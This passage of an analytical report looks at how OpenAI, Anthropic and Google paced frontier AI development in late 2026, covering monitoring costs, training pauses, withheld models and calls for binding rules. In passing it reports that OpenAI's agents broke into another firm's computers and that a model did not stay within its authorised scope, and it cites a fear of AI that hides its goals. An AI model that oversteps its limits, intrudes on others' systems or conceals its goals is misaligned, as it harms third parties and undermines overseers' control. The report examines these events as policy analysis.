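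The permanent safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it monitored all its research at that rate, about 83% of its research computing power would be left for the research itself. In Gan's simulation, where research speed rises with the square root of computing power, that would slow research by about 9%, or roughly a month a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. Even so, ongoing safeguards can reduce a company's lead without a pause.

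According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. OpenAI later built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives both the training pauses and the withheld model as examples of pacing.

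These pauses are weak evidence that a company would give up a lead voluntarily. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers has to repair its systems anyway, for legal and security reasons. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it acted on its own test results before any release. In the war games, though, no team that was ready to deploy its final system chose to delay. Still, a leader does sometimes stop, at least when it has seen a failure and the stop is brief. Kokotajlo feared a system that hides its goals, in which case its developers would see no failure that would prompt them to stop.

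### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches.

Amodei's estimate concerns a delayed release. A delay gives competitors time to launch comparable products, so the leader loses customers. But competitors cannot copy the model's outputs until it is released, and Anthropic could keep using the model in its own work. A company that delays a release may therefore lose much of its commercial lead but far less of its capability lead. Amodei did not separate the two kinds of lead, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked his estimate.

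The second delay affected development. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei announced this on 30 November in a follow-up to a September essay. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and that it would extend the delay if not satisfied by January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

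For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use it to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. The aim is to give people time to study the model before the company uses it to build the next one.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are so close together and their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had stopped all its capability work for six weeks, it would have given up about a fifth of the lead in the earlier example. It postponed only one stage of one model, so it probably lost much less ground to a Chinese follower. But six weeks could be long enough for an American company a few weeks behind to take first place.

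The effect of the delay also depends on how fast the company is moving. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff by invitation. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, even if the company lost six weeks entirely, it would still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress. This fits Amodei's request in September, in which he wrote that progress would still seem fast.

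Outsiders cannot easily confirm Anthropic's delay. The blogger at Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. He still believes something in the schedule moved, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law gives investors and rivals some assurance, but only about companies that sell shares, and the inspectors in the plans for mutual restraint would need to know much more.

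Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, it makes it harder to argue that markets will punish any company that slows down.

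### What rivals did in the same weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident and ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during its own training delay. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace, not halt it.

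Google may have slowed down less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic was delaying its next model and OpenAI was holding one back. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but public launches are easy to check. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

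The timing of these launches doesn't suggest that rivals were exploiting an opening. Companies prepare a frontier model for months, so Anthropic must have finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause. Google's last launch came at most about three weeks after Anthropic's October disclosure. If rivals learned of OpenAI's August pause from the company's post, they couldn't have responded while it lasted, because the post describes the pause in the past tense.

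A real response to a slowdown would show up first in how companies divide their computing power. Gan's model of competing companies predicts that rivals would use a smaller share for research. Outsiders could not see a change in either direction without access to the companies' internal records. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could see it if several companies admitted them and let them compare findings.

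No one could detect an effect on America's lead over China either. A delay of two to six weeks is too short to show in Epoch AI's estimates of that lead, which vary by months, especially as other American companies kept advancing. America's lead depends on its best system, so one company's pause narrows it only if no other American company is close behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at different times, without an agreement and on terms that each set for itself, so they were not a coalition. Their main competitors also operate under the US government, which could impose a common limit on all of them but not on a Chinese company. These events therefore come closer to testing whether one American company can pause while competing with another than whether China would slow down in response. Even on that narrower question, there is no way to know what Google or Anthropic would have released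 if OpenAI had not paused.

### Calls for rules that bind everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had advanced extremely fast since about the summer. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation and described what Anthropic had voluntarily done towards them. He wants companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models, and to accept independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe models. He also wants evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", limits on capability that rise only as safety improves, and a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next.

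The waiting period shows why he wants a law. Anthropic's own rule lasts 14 days, but he suggests that Congress require 60 to 90. If only one company kept its newest model out of research for 90 days, it could lose much of a lead of a few months, whereas a rule for all American companies would leave their order roughly unchanged. They would still lose some ground to Chinese developers, but it should be well under three months' worth, since they could keep using older models for research.

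Amodei called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thus holds that a leader can give up a small part of its lead now, as long as it remains ahead. In their open letter, AI company employees went further in one respect by asking the government to support international work on pacing, which would also be needed to slow a follower abroad.

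Amodei thinks rivals might copy a careful company to compete for staff, rather than out of fear. The blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. Restraint could plausibly spread this way among firms that recruit from the same pool of researchers, but this would do little to influence a government, or a company in China that seldom competes with Anthropic for staff. Thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race as well.

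OpenAI responded within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers continue without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. It said it had paused its own training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

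This is the problem of hidden work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and OpenAI's proposed yardstick does not yet solve it. The company would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

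The two companies' proposals are similar enough to suggest that each would accept limits if the other did. But the companies are also competitors that would gain from rules they had helped write. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this complaint about Amodei's plan. He argued that rules suited to firms that can afford many lawyers would keep new competitors out, and that Amodei had not considered how anyone would control the regulator.

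Some lawmakers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and promoted a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). AI safety experts also told the outlet that Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Congress will take up the question under Democratic control, which begins in January 2027, the month Anthropic is due to decide whether to begin training its next model.
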